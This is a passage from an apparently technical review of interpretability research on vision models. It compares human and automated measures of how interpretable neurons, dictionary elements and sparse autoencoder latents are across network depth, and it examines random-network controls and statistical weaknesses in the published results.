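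Borowski and colleagues had expected visualisations of lower layers to be easier, but the scores showed no clear trend with depth. Only the first and last modules tested, mixed3a and mixed5b, seemed slightly harder than the rest, an impression based on five neurons per module and ten answers per neuron for each kind of example. The experiment did not test the earlier layers conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2, where the case for reading neurons is strongest.

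The way photographs were ranked and shown probably makes early neurons seem harder to interpret than they are. The team averaged each neuron's response over the whole image, so a weak response everywhere can outrank a strong response in a few places. In mixed3a, which has 784 positions, a response of 1 everywhere gives an average of 1, while a response of 100 at five positions gives only 0.64. Observers then saw whole photographs without the relevant patch marked, although each response in mixed3a or mixed3b depends on a square at most 91 pixels wide. When a late neuron responds to dogs, by contrast, observers can usually find the dog easily.

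Still, observers can get the answer right without understanding much. The team says it was often surprised when people picked the correct image, and it could not tell how they had done it.

### Scores by depth in nine networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the task on nine networks. They thought larger networks might have clearer neurons, because having more neurons would reduce the need for superposition. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about one million images to 400 million.

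The team drew 84 units from each network, choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that the wide late layers would not dominate the sample. Thirty people judged each unit. When the examples were photographs, every network scored about 80 per cent, and none was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest of them.

The team also correlated each layer's average score with its depth in the network. A positive correlation means that deeper layers tended to score higher.

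| Network | Correlation with depth |
|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | 0.28 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, trained to resist adversarial images | 0.09 |
| WideResNet-50 | −0.16 |
| ConvNeXt-B | −0.09 |
| ViT-B | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50, trained on captioned images (CLIP) | 0.39 |
| ViT-B, trained on captioned images (CLIP) | 0.64 |

Seven of the nine correlations are positive, though only the two for CLIP networks are significant. If neurons became harder to understand with depth, most of the correlations should be negative. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that, in the CLIP networks, training on very large datasets may make later layers clearer at the expense of early ones.

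This doesn't fit well with the usual account, in which polysemantic neurons become more common with depth. Again, one possible reason is that the sample leaves out the start of the network. The team skipped the first convolutions because their filters can be read directly, and in InceptionV1 it sampled only units from the Inception modules. If the clearest neurons are in the skipped layers, the correlations would miss the steepest part of the decline in clarity.

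Another limitation is that the task uses only the extremes of a neuron's activation range, so a neuron with one strong meaning and several weak ones, like many in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, would score well.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people understand a neuron's responses below its strongest activations. They kept the same examples but took the two new photographs from less extreme points, starting with the 99th percentile, where an image still activates the neuron more than 99 per cent of images do. Scores fell sharply in both networks tested, ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With feature visualisations as examples, scores were already close to chance at the 99th percentile. A neuron's score in the easy version was also a poor predictor of how much it would fall in the harder ones.

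So a score of 80 per cent means that people can usually recognise what activates a neuron most strongly. It is weak evidence that they know what the neuron does in general, whether the neuron is in an early or a late layer. The photographs that the Circuits team sorted by hand are better evidence of general behaviour, but they cover only neuron 379.

### Neurons against dictionary elements

Unlike the work above, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with an alternative, dictionary elements. It used the same task with two convolutional classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Of the 481 people recruited, 392 completed the experiments successfully. Each person judged either neurons or dictionary elements.

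The study used 80 neurons per network. Its first version, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), explains that those for ResNet50 came, with small changes, from the sample of Zimmermann and colleagues, and were spread over 43 layers. For each neuron the team built a small dictionary:

1. Find the 300 images that activate the neuron most.
2. Record how the neuron's whole layer responds to them, as a matrix *A* with one row per image and one column per neuron.
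3. Use NMF to approximate *A* as a product *UV*. The ten rows of *V* are the dictionary elements, each with one weight per neuron, and *U* gives the amount of each element in each image.
4. Keep the element that is active most often, and illustrate it with the images that contain most of it.

The team considered choosing the element at random, but that might have picked one that captured only noise. Choosing the element with the most influence on the output would have favoured the dictionary, because nobody had chosen the neurons that way. In ResNet50, however, the elements and neurons had similar influence.

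Participants can also solve the original task without working out what the neuron responds to. If all the weakly activating examples show monkeys and only one of the two new photographs does, they can pick the other. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants reported doing this. In a second experiment, Colin and colleagues therefore chose weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, or from broader categories where they could not find enough. They also used this version for VGG16.

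| Experiment | Dictionary elements | Neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 83.5% | 78.8% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 85.1% | 76.2% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16, matched categories | 81.5% | 77.1% | 4.4 points |

All three differences are significant. They somewhat understate the effect, because guessing raises low scores more than high ones. If people either recognise the pattern or guess, a score of 76.2 per cent means that they recognised it in 52 per cent of trials, and 85.1 per cent means 70 per cent.

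However, the significance tests compare groups of people. They show that another group would probably get similar results with these units, but they don't show that another sample of 80 units would give the same difference.

This is the best direct evidence that dictionary elements are clearer than neurons to human observers. But the task measures whether a set of images looks coherent, and the procedure for choosing elements largely ensures that their images do. For example, a neuron might respond to cat faces and car fronts, with 180 cats and 120 cars among its top 300 images. NMF would probably find one element for each, and the cat element would be chosen because it is active more often. Observers would then see a mixture of cats and cars for the neuron, but only cats for the element.

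The element is clearer, but it describes only part of what the neuron responds to. Fully replacing the neuron would also require the car element and perhaps some of the other eight, which the observers never saw. The experiment shows a gain in clarity but does not test coverage.

A related problem with the comparison is that images sharing an NMF element resemble one another in the activity of a whole layer, while a neuron's top images need only be similar in one number, the neuron's activation. Sorting the neuron's 300 images by almost any sensible measure of similarity might produce a more coherent set. A control group that saw the images sorted in some other way would show how much of the advantage comes from the dictionary.

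Some of the advantage may also be unrelated to superposition. Dey et al. (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, report that principal components are significantly more interpretable than neurons in AlexNet, an older convolutional classifier. Principal components are the directions in which activity varies most. They are at right angles to one another and never outnumber the neurons, so they cannot separate features that share dimensions. Their advantage over neurons therefore suggests that neurons can be a poor basis even without superposition.

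Colin and colleagues' dictionaries differ greatly from the SAEs in the previous section. Each has ten elements and was trained on 300 images selected using a single neuron, while Gorton's SAEs had hundreds of latents and were trained on about ten million activation vectors. Colin and colleagues leave dictionaries for whole layers to future work.

### Whether the advantage grows with depth

Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage of dictionary elements increases in deeper layers. Their evidence is a set of correlations between each unit's score and its relative depth, from the two experiments with matched categories:

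| | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary elements | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Neurons | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The correlations for dictionary elements are significant, and those for neurons are not, once the team corrects for running several tests. (Without the correction, the 0.24 would count as significant too.)

That pattern does not establish that the two correlations differ. A result just inside the threshold and another just outside it can be almost identical. The claim about a growing advantage needs a test of the difference itself, and a rough one is easy to do. Fisher's method converts each correlation *r* to artanh *r*, which has a nearly constant standard error, and then compares the two:

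$$z = \frac{\operatorname{artanh} r_1 - \operatorname{artanh} r_2}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1-3} + \frac{1}{n_2-3}}}$$

With 80 units of each kind, the denominator is 0.161. For ResNet50 the numerator is 0.365 − 0.090 = 0.275, which gives *z* ≈ 1.7. For VGG16 it is 0.400 − 0.245 = 0.155, which gives *z* ≈ 1.0. Both values are below the usual threshold of 1.96, so neither difference is significant.

This test treats the two samples as independent, but each element comes from one of the neurons. If neurons that are easy for observers tend to have elements that are also easy, a test that accounts for the pairing would be more sensitive. If the scores of neurons and their elements had a correlation of 0.3, *z* would rise to about 2.0 for ResNet50 and 1.1 for VGG16. The proper analysis would subtract each neuron's score from its element's score and correlate the difference with depth. The trend is in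 the same direction in both networks, so the elements' advantage more likely than not grows with depth, but the published correlations don't prove it.

Here the neurons' scores rise slightly with depth, if they change at all, as they did in most of the networks Zimmermann and colleagues studied. Any growth in the dictionaries' advantage therefore comes from their elements becoming clearer. This differs from the usual view that dictionaries become necessary because neurons stop making sense.

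The difference in the earliest layers matters most for the question of a changeover. Colin and colleagues plot scores against depth, but they test only the overall trend and give no separate result for early layers. Their correlations can be used to estimate roughly where the trend lines start. If the units are spread evenly over the network and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the figure Zimmermann and colleagues found in a pilot study, then a correlation of *r* corresponds to a rise of about 52*r* points from the first layer to the last.

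In ResNet50, that means a rise of 18 points for dictionary elements and 5 for neurons. The elements lead by 8.9 points on average, so their lead would grow from about 2 points at the start of the network to 16 at the end. In VGG16, it would grow from about 1 point to 8.

These estimates are what one would expect if neurons were about as good as dictionary elements in the first layers, but they are very imprecise. The margin of error at the start of ResNet50 would be around nine points either way, so the data are consistent with both a lead of 10 points and no lead at all. A straight line also cannot show a changeover, because it cannot stay flat and then rise. To find one, a study would need many more units from the first layers. If the units are spread evenly, the first fifth of the network contributes only 16 neurons. In ResNet50, all the units come from the four main blocks, so the first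 convolution, the counterpart of conv2d0, is missing here too.

### How closely the elements match single neurons

Colin and colleagues also measured axis alignment, which needs no observers. They used a sparsity measure that Patrik Hoyer introduced in 2004. For an element with weights *w* on the *n* neurons of a layer, it is

$$H(w) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert w \rVert_1 / \lVert w \rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

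The numerator contains the sum of the absolute values of the weights in *w*, divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. This ratio is 1 if one neuron has all the weight, which gives a score of 1, and √*n* if all *n* neurons have equal weight, which gives a score of 0.

The average score was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. In a layer with 256 neurons, an element with equal weight on *k* of them scores (16 − √*k*)/15, so a score of 0.40 corresponds to 100 neurons and 0.45 to about 86. A random direction with normally distributed weights scores about 0.22 in such a layer. The elements are therefore closer to the neuron axes than random directions are, but far from being single neurons.

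That is only one possible reading, because the measure is sensitive to many tiny weights and very different elements can have the same score. Suppose an element has one large weight and spreads the rest evenly over the other 255 neurons. It scores 0.40 when its cosine similarity with the main neuron is 0.82. An element with equal weight on 100 neurons also scores 0.40. Most people would call the first element a slightly blurred version of one neuron, but not the second. An average of 0.40 could come from either kind, and reporting each element's cosine similarity with its nearest neuron would distinguish them.

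The small dictionaries also lower the score. Ten elements must account for the activity of a whole layer, so each has to cover many neurons even if every neuron is a perfect feature. If ten elements split 256 neurons equally, each would cover about 26 and score 0.73.

The team takes ResNet50's lower alignment as a sign that it has more superposition than VGG16. This would explain why ResNet50 scored higher than VGG16 when observers judged dictionary elements (85.1 against 81.5 per cent) but not when they judged neurons. The abstract of the published version more cautiously describes ResNet50's representations as "more distributed and potentially more superposed". This caution is reasonable because features can be spread over many neurons without outnumbering them.

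These figures are averages over whole networks. Reporting the same measure layer by layer would give direct evidence about the depth at which neurons give way to sparse autoencoders. If neurons suffice in early layers, alignment should start high and fall with depth, provided the dictionaries are large enough for an element to match a single neuron.

### Right answers by elimination

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much the shortcut in the two-image task helps. They kept the weakly activating examples but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the neuron's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images carry almost no information about what the neuron responds to, but people still scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent on the vision transformer ViT-B/32, both significantly above the 50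 per cent expected from guessing.

Observers must have worked out what the neuron did not respond to. The advantage this gave them differs between networks by enough to change their ranking. In the experiments of Zimmermann and colleagues, observers scored 83 per cent on ResNet-50 and 80 per cent on ViT-B/32. However, ViT-B/32 ranks higher when each score is measured from that network's own baseline, with a gain of 27 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

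The same problem could affect the comparison between neurons and dictionary elements, because nobody measured a baseline for the elements, but it is unlikely to explain the elements' whole advantage. If the baseline for neurons in ResNet50 is 60 per cent, a score of 78.8 per cent means that people recognised the pattern in 47 per cent of trials. For elements to be no better than that, their baseline would have to be about 69 per cent. The experiment with matched categories also counts against this explanation, because it made elimination harder and the elements' advantage grew from 4.7 points to 8.9.

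The trends with depth are more vulnerable to elimination. Late units tend to respond to particular kinds of object, so their weakly activating images may well come from recognisably different categories, which makes them easy to eliminate. Early units respond to edges and textures that occur in photographs of almost anything. Elimination could therefore raise scores more in late layers than in early ones, and produce a positive correlation between score and depth even if units at every depth were equally clear. Matching the categories should reduce this effect, but Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and judged the matching only partly successful.

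To find out, one could repeat the test with uninformative examples at several depths, separately for neurons and elements. Until then, the scores of early and late layers are not strictly comparable, and the fact that neurons' scores do not decline with depth is only weak evidence that late neurons are as clear as early ones.

### Pointing and describing

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaces the two-image task with two tasks that people cannot solve by elimination. In both, people see a feature visualisation, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature is active. They then either click where they expect the feature to be in a new photograph or describe the feature in a sentence.

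The score for a click depends on *p*, the share of the new image's heatmap that has lower values than the chosen spot. A click on a spot with exactly the average value scores 0.5. If *p*_μ is the share of the heatmap below that average, the score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a feature active in one small spot, *p*_μ might be 0.8. A click at *p* = 0.9 then scores 0.75, and one at *p* = 0.4 scores 0.25. The team calls 0.5 the chance level, although someone clicking at random on this heatmap would average 0.35.

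The team used an image-and-text model to score how well each description fitted the images, and a language model to score how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed. The first score depends on what the image-and-text model has learned, which is also a problem for fully automated versions of these tests.

The experiments covered six vision transformers and included 377 people whose answers passed the quality checks. People could locate the features of ViT-B, which was trained on labelled images, better than those of four newer general-purpose models of about the same size. Its median click score was 86 out of 100, compared with 71 to 80 for the other four. ViT-B also did better on the descriptions. Models that were better at classifying or segmenting images did not have more interpretable features.

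These results cannot show the depth at which neurons give way to SAE latents. All the features are latents of SAEs trained on the final layer the team examined in each model, so there is no early layer for comparison. The main experiment also includes no neurons. The team assumed that neurons are often polysemantic and used SAEs to avoid the problem, so the study ranks models by the clarity of their latents and does not test whether latents were needed.

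The click task would still suit an experiment on depth better than the two-image task, because its heatmaps show people which patch of a photograph matters. People don't have that information when they judge an early neuron from whole images. However, across the six models, features confined to small regions were much easier to locate and describe. Edges and textures can cover most of a photograph, so a simple early feature might score poorly because it is active almost everywhere. An experiment could avoid most of that bias by comparing a neuron with a dictionary element from the same layer that is about as widely active.

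## Automated scores and the controls they need

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. Klindt and colleagues put the cost of Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment at $12,000. An automated score replaces the human observer with a computation, usually of how similar a unit's maximally activating images are to one another. It can cover every unit in every layer, which is necessary when looking for the depth at which individual neurons give way to sparse autoencoders. But factors other than how interpretable a unit is also affect these scores, and some of those factors change with depth.

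### Similarity as a stand-in for the observer

Klindt and colleagues define a unit's interpretability index as the average similarity between the five images that activate it most. Their main measure of similarity, LPIPS, passes two images through a trained classifier and compares their activations in several layers. Because LPIPS measures distance, the index is negative, and values closer to zero are better.

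To test whether LPIPS matches human judgments of similarity, the team repeated the two-image task from the human experiments. In each trial, they used LPIPS to choose the new photograph most similar to any of the nine strongly activating examples. They then compared these choices with the participants' on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement reached 0.71 in the early part of ResNet50 and was weaker in later layers. InceptionV1 and the CLIP version of ResNet50 also showed agreement in the early layers.

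So the index is a moderately good substitute for human judgment early in a network, where the claim about neurons most needs testing. It is a poor tool for comparing depths, though, because a drop in the average index from the first layers to the last could mean either that the units become harder to interpret or that the index becomes less accurate.

### An early layer where clusters beat neurons

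The team then used the index to compare neurons with other directions in "layer 1" of a ResNet50 trained to sort the tiny images of CIFAR-10 into ten categories. "Layer 1" is the first group of blocks, which ends at the network's tenth layer and has 256 neurons. The team averaged each neuron's response over the whole image, so each image gave one vector of 256 numbers.

The best directions came from K-means, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups and represents each group by its centre. With 256 groups, the same as the number of neurons, the centres scored clearly higher than the neurons. They also scored higher than principal components, NMF and an SAE, whose best average was −0.0188 compared with −0.0159 for K-means. The SAE's latents scored higher than the neurons too. Using 128 or 512 groups made little difference.

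If the neurons were this layer's features, other directions should not be clearer. The result is therefore evidence against the view that neurons suffice in early layers, at least if "suffice" means that a dictionary would be no clearer. It deserves some weight because few studies have scored neurons and dictionary elements in the same early layer.

K-means puts each image in exactly one group, so it is a sparse code with a single active element. A photograph of a cat on a red sofa has to go with the cats, the red things or the sofas. The groups can be very coherent without capturing everything the layer represents in an image. An SAE has the harder job of rebuilding each vector from several latents at once, so its lead over the neurons, though smaller than that of K-means, is probably the more relevant result.

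Another of the team's tests suggests that much of the gain comes from pooling many neurons, whatever they respond to. The team split the neurons into the 128 with the highest index and the 128 with the lowest, and ran K-means on each half. Both halves gave directions clearer than the neurons, and the two sets scored about the same. If the best neurons had already been features, clustering them should have helped little.

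The gain also depended on how the team measured similarity. It was largest when similar images were those with the same average colour, smaller with LPIPS, and smallest when they were those in the same category. Many of the clusters may therefore be groups of mostly green or mostly blue images, so their meaning would be clear but not very informative.

In the same analysis of brain scans, recorded while people looked at photographs, clusters were clearer than single voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) in every visual area. The gain tended to be larger in early areas when the team compared colours, and in higher areas when it compared categories. A voxel pools the activity of many cells, so this is not evidence about neurons. But it shows that a researcher who compared only colours could reach the opposite conclusion from one who compared only categories about the depth at which a dictionary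 helps most.

Finally, the team repeated the comparison on a network with random, untrained weights. The clusters already beat the neurons there, so training did not create the gap. Training did change what the units responded to, from properties such as colour towards image categories.

There are two possible explanations for the gap in both networks. The gap may be real, since an untrained neuron is a random mixture of its inputs. There is no reason to expect it to have one meaning, so almost any sensible clustering ought to be clearer, and the trained neurons never became clear enough to close the gap. Or the gap may come largely from the method, which compares images that match on 256 numbers with images that match on one. Either way, the gap in the trained network is not by itself evidence of superposition, because the untrained network also has a gap and had not learned any features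 to superpose.

The team also looked for pairs of neurons whose summed activity was clearer than that of either neuron alone. Most pairs were worse, but a good fraction were better, and the neurons with the highest index gained least from pairing. This last result fits the idea that some neurons are already features. It would also arise by chance, because 256 neurons form 32,640 pairs, and a low-scoring neuron has more room to improve when it is paired with the best of 255 others.

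### A score fitted to human judgements

Zimmermann and colleagues released a dataset of more than 130,000 responses from the human experiments so that others could build automated measures. In these data, how well people understood a neuron had no meaningful relation to how often it activated or to the contrast in its activation maps, which rules out both as simple measures. SAE training rewards sparse activity, but given this result, one can't take a latent's sparsity as a sign that people will understand it.

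In 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel introduced a better machine interpretability score in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The score correlates well with the human results, and the team checked its predictions in a new experiment with people. According to the paper's interactive companion, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score also ranks the networks in the same order as people did.

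Ranking networks is an easier test for a score than ranking depths, because each network's average mixes early and late units. A score that was too high for late layers and too low for early ones could still rank the networks correctly. Before using the score to find a changeover depth, one would want to measure its agreement with people separately for each part of the network, as Klindt and colleagues did for their index.

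### The monosemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the score that later work on vision SAEs discusses most. Instead of taking a fixed number of top images, it uses all images and weights them by how strongly they activate the unit. The team first rescales the unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If *a*_n is the rescaled activation for image *n*, and *s*_nm is the similarity of images *n* and *m* according to a separate vision model, the score is a weighted average over all pairs:

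$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

(The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. A unit active in 1 per cent of images could then score at most about 0.0001, while the paper reports scores up to 1.00, so the team presumably computed the version above.)

People agree with the score fairly well. In a study with 1,000 questions, 71 participants compared the top images of two units and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority choice matched the score 79 per cent of the time. Agreement was 56 per cent when the two units' scores were within 0.1 of each other and 94 per cent when they were more than 0.8 apart.

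The team applied the score to a large CLIP vision transformer, training SAEs on the residual stream after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23 and on the model's final output. The table gives the highest score any unit reached in BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the TopK rule to a whole batch of images at once.

| Layer | Original coordinates | SAE, expansion factor 1 | SAE, factor 8 | SAE, factor 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
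| 11 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 17 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 22 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 23 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Final output | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

These results strongly favor SAEs at every depth tested, but the comparison leaves out the model's real neurons, the hidden units of its MLPs. The units the paper calls neurons are coordinates of the residual stream or of the output, and there was little reason to expect those to be meaningful. The comparison also leaves out early layers, since the first layer tested, layer 11, is nearly halfway through the model's 24.

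The size of the gap is also suspicious. A score of 0.01 for the *best* of about a thousand coordinates is lower than one would expect even from poor units, and the formula explains why. Suppose there are 10,000 images, ten of which show koalas. Any two koala pictures have a similarity of 0.9, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.01. Now compare two units:

- A latent has activation 1 for the koalas and 0 for everything else. Only koala pairs have any weight, so it scores 0.9.
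- A coordinate has activation 1 for the koalas and about 0.5 for everything else. The 45 koala pairs have a weight of 1 each, but nearly 50 million other pairs have a weight of 0.25, and it scores 0.01.

Both units have the same ten top images, and a person would judge them equally clear. The score separates them by how active they are on the other images. A residual coordinate takes positive and negative values for every image, so rescaling leaves most activations in the middle of the range, as in the second case. SAE training ensures that a latent is zero for most images, so the comparison mostly shows that SAE latents are sparse. The human study does not resolve this because participants saw only top images.

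It is reasonable for the score to penalise a unit that is half active for everything, because such a unit is less useful as a koala detector. But the score then measures clarity and sparsity together, and one has to separate the two before saying that the dictionary is clearer. Neurons that follow a ReLU would be penalised less, since many of them are zero for many images. Neurons in InceptionV1 could easily outscore CLIP's residual coordinates for that reason alone.

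Reporting the highest score also favours large dictionaries. The SAEs with an expansion factor of 64 have 65,536 latents at the four residual layers, compared with 1,024 coordinates. Even if every unit's score came from the same normal distribution, the best of 65,536 would on average be about one standard deviation higher than the best of 1,024. This bias can't explain the results in the column for a factor of 1, where the numbers of units are equal. But it makes the last column nearly useless for comparing layers, because every entry has reached the maximum score.

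### When the scores disagree

The score also depends on the vision model used to measure similarity. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, computed it with three models. The average similarity between two images from the dataset is 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. The same SAEs scored highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3, as expected, because a unit that responded to images at random would score about the average similarity for the model used.

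An alternative score needs no outside model. It represents each image as the set of latents that are more active than usual, and scores a latent by how much these sets overlap among the images that activate it. The overlap between two images is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. The correlation between this score and the older one, which uses an outside model, was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs when that model was DINOv3, but ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 when it was CLIP.

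This removes one dependence but introduces another, because the dictionary is now used to evaluate itself. If two images each have ten active latents and share one, the overlap is 1/19, or 0.05. If the dictionary contains five copies of the shared latent, the overlap rises to 5/23, or 0.22, even though the latents are no easier to interpret. To catch such cases, Filus and Pokuciński suggest separately checking how varied the images are.

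Both scores correlate with how much a classifier relies on a single latent to recognize a category. For each SAE, Filus and Pokuciński trained a simple classifier on the latents and removed the latent that mattered most for a category. The higher the SAE's average score, the more accuracy the classifier lost on that category, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. But the SAEs also differed in how many latents could be active at once, which may explain part of the correlation. An SAE with fewer active latents will tend to concentrate a category in one of them.

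Chiaburu and colleagues score a latent by how well a language model can predict its activations from image captions. A captioning model describes each cell of a 4-by-4 grid laid over an image. The language model reads the captions for five images that strongly activate the latent, along with the latent's activation in each cell, and guesses what the latent responds to. It then uses only that guess and new captions to predict the activations for ten more images, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. When the team shuffled the captions, the average score fell from 0.35 to about zero.

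The team has only limited evidence that the language model's scores match human judgement. The model's scores and people's correlated at 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), based on 14 images and only two latents, one for branches and one for water.

Chiaburu and colleagues compared this score with six other measures across 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and dataset. Only three pairs of measures correlated strongly, all involving sparsity or the arrangement of the dictionary, and two of the three correlated in the opposite direction to what theory suggests. Neither the new score nor the monosemanticity score correlated strongly with any other measure.

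The two scores rank the SAEs differently. In all nine pairings of model and dataset, the average monosemanticity score rose with the share of latents active at a time, so the sparsest type, with under 1 per cent active, scored lowest. That type had the highest score for descriptions in six of the nine. The printed formula would make monosemanticity scores rise with density, because dividing by all pairs lowers the score of any latent that is usually inactive. Pach and colleagues found the opposite pattern, so the two teams may have computed different quantities under the same name.

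A lack of correlation across 27 data points that mix three datasets and three vision models is not very strong evidence. Differences between datasets could hide a relationship that holds within each one. Still, a claim that SAEs become more useful with depth would be hard to trust if it held on only one of these measures.

Scores based on words can underrate detectors in early layers. A caption for a cell 56 pixels wide might mention "brown feathers" but is unlikely to record that an edge runs at 30 degrees, so an orientation detector would get a low score. More generally, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes structural shortcuts in evaluation data that can inflate scores of this type and so affect any ranking of dictionaries that relies on them.

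### Checking latents against labelled concepts

A stricter approach starts from concepts that people have already marked in images. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used photographs of birds labelled with attributes such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. For each concept, they looked for up to three latents that together switch on in images showing it. They scored the match by combining precision (the share of images switching on the latents that show the concept) and recall (the share of images showing the concept that switch on the latents).

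A match could still be accidental, since latents for "striped belly" might respond to the kind of branch striped birds sit on. The team therefore used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain belly and a spotted one. If the latents encode the attribute, they should switch on or off with the edit.

They then ran each measure on trained SAEs, on an SAE with random weights, and on random activations. The match with labels fell clearly in the two random conditions, and the response to edits fell almost to zero. The monosemanticity score, averaged over all latents, barely changed. The team acknowledges that the score wasn't designed to judge a whole SAE, but anyone using it to compare depths would average it over each layer.

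An untrained SAE matched the labels better as its dictionary grew, because more random latents give more chances of a lucky match. Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained score from the score of a trained SAE of the same size. After that correction, bigger dictionaries still often matched the labels better, but the largest ones tended to respond less reliably to the edits. This looks like a good argument for moderate sizes.

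A classifier trained directly on CLIP's output recognised the bird attributes much better than the matched latents did, so the SAEs' individual latents did not capture all of the model's information about known concepts. The study does not report whether neurons would do better, and all its SAEs work on a model's final embeddings. Applying the method to early layers would need images labelled with edge angles, textures and curves. Such images would be fairly easy to draw; the Circuits team drew images of curves for its curve detectors.

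### Random networks and random dictionaries

A random control can randomize either the network or the SAE's dictionary. Training an SAE on a network with random weights shows how much of a score comes from the data and the method rather than from anything the network learned. Using a random dictionary on a trained network shows how much the SAE's own training adds to the score.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the first control on language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at many depths, asked a language model to explain a sample of latents, and tested whether the explanations picked out the right words. In the larger models, latents from randomised networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones. Replacing each word's input vector with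 fresh noise every time the word appeared lowered the score almost to chance, so much of what the explanations describe must come from the text itself.

Latents from the randomised networks mostly responded to one word or a few at every depth, while those from the trained networks became less tied to particular words in deeper layers. The average score did not reflect this difference, because a latent that responds to one word is very easy to explain.

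Similarly, the units in Klindt and colleagues' untrained vision network mostly tracked simple properties such as colour. This suggests that a random control is hardest to beat in early layers, where trained features are also simple. Without that control, researchers would credit early-layer dictionaries with structure that any network passes on from its input.

Random networks do not always do so well. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in one-layer language models. Medical images are another example. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the outputs of two vision models for more than 900,000 CT and MRI images, and on the outputs of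 an untrained copy of one of the models. They scored each latent by whether its top ten images showed the same organs, and only a few organs, then averaged the scores of each SAE's ten best latents.

| Model | Range of scores over 32 SAEs |
|---|---|
| DINOv3, a general-purpose model | 0.356–0.714 |
| BiomedParse, a medical model | 0.036–0.394 |
| BiomedParse with random weights | 0.038–0.202 |

DINOv3 scores well above the random-weights control, but BiomedParse's range overlaps with the control's, and its worst SAE scores slightly lower than the control's worst. The paper's claim that the control falls well below both trained models therefore holds only for DINOv3. Comparing each SAE with the control SAE that has the same settings would show how often training helped. DINOv3 also has a different architecture from the control, so strictly speaking it lacks a random baseline of its own.

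Reconstruction was a much worse guide. SAEs explained up to 91.5 per cent of the variance in the random network's output, close to the best result for the trained medical model, even though the random network's output was of little use for recognising anatomy.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. All four types of SAE reproduced about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

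One study of language models compared normal SAEs with versions whose learning was restricted. Its best-known result is that a dictionary kept close to its random starting directions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normal one. The restriction was fairly loose, however. Each element had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which still allows a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to the start. The encoder, which determines when a latent switches on, could also learn without any restriction. With this much freedom to learn, it isn't very surprising that people or language models can explain the latents.

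A harsher test freezes the encoder at random values, so training can change only the thresholds and the dictionary elements. About 30 per cent of the resulting latents still scored above 0.7. This falls far short of a trained SAE, but it is enough to fill a page with convincing examples.

The same paper uses random SAEs as a control at several depths of a vision model, which is rare. The team took existing SAEs for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of a 12-layer CLIP transformer and made random SAEs of the same shape. They selected latents that were active less than 0.1 per cent of the time and looked at images from four levels of activation. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 had clearer meanings than the random ones. Many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the difference from the random SAEs was not always sharp.

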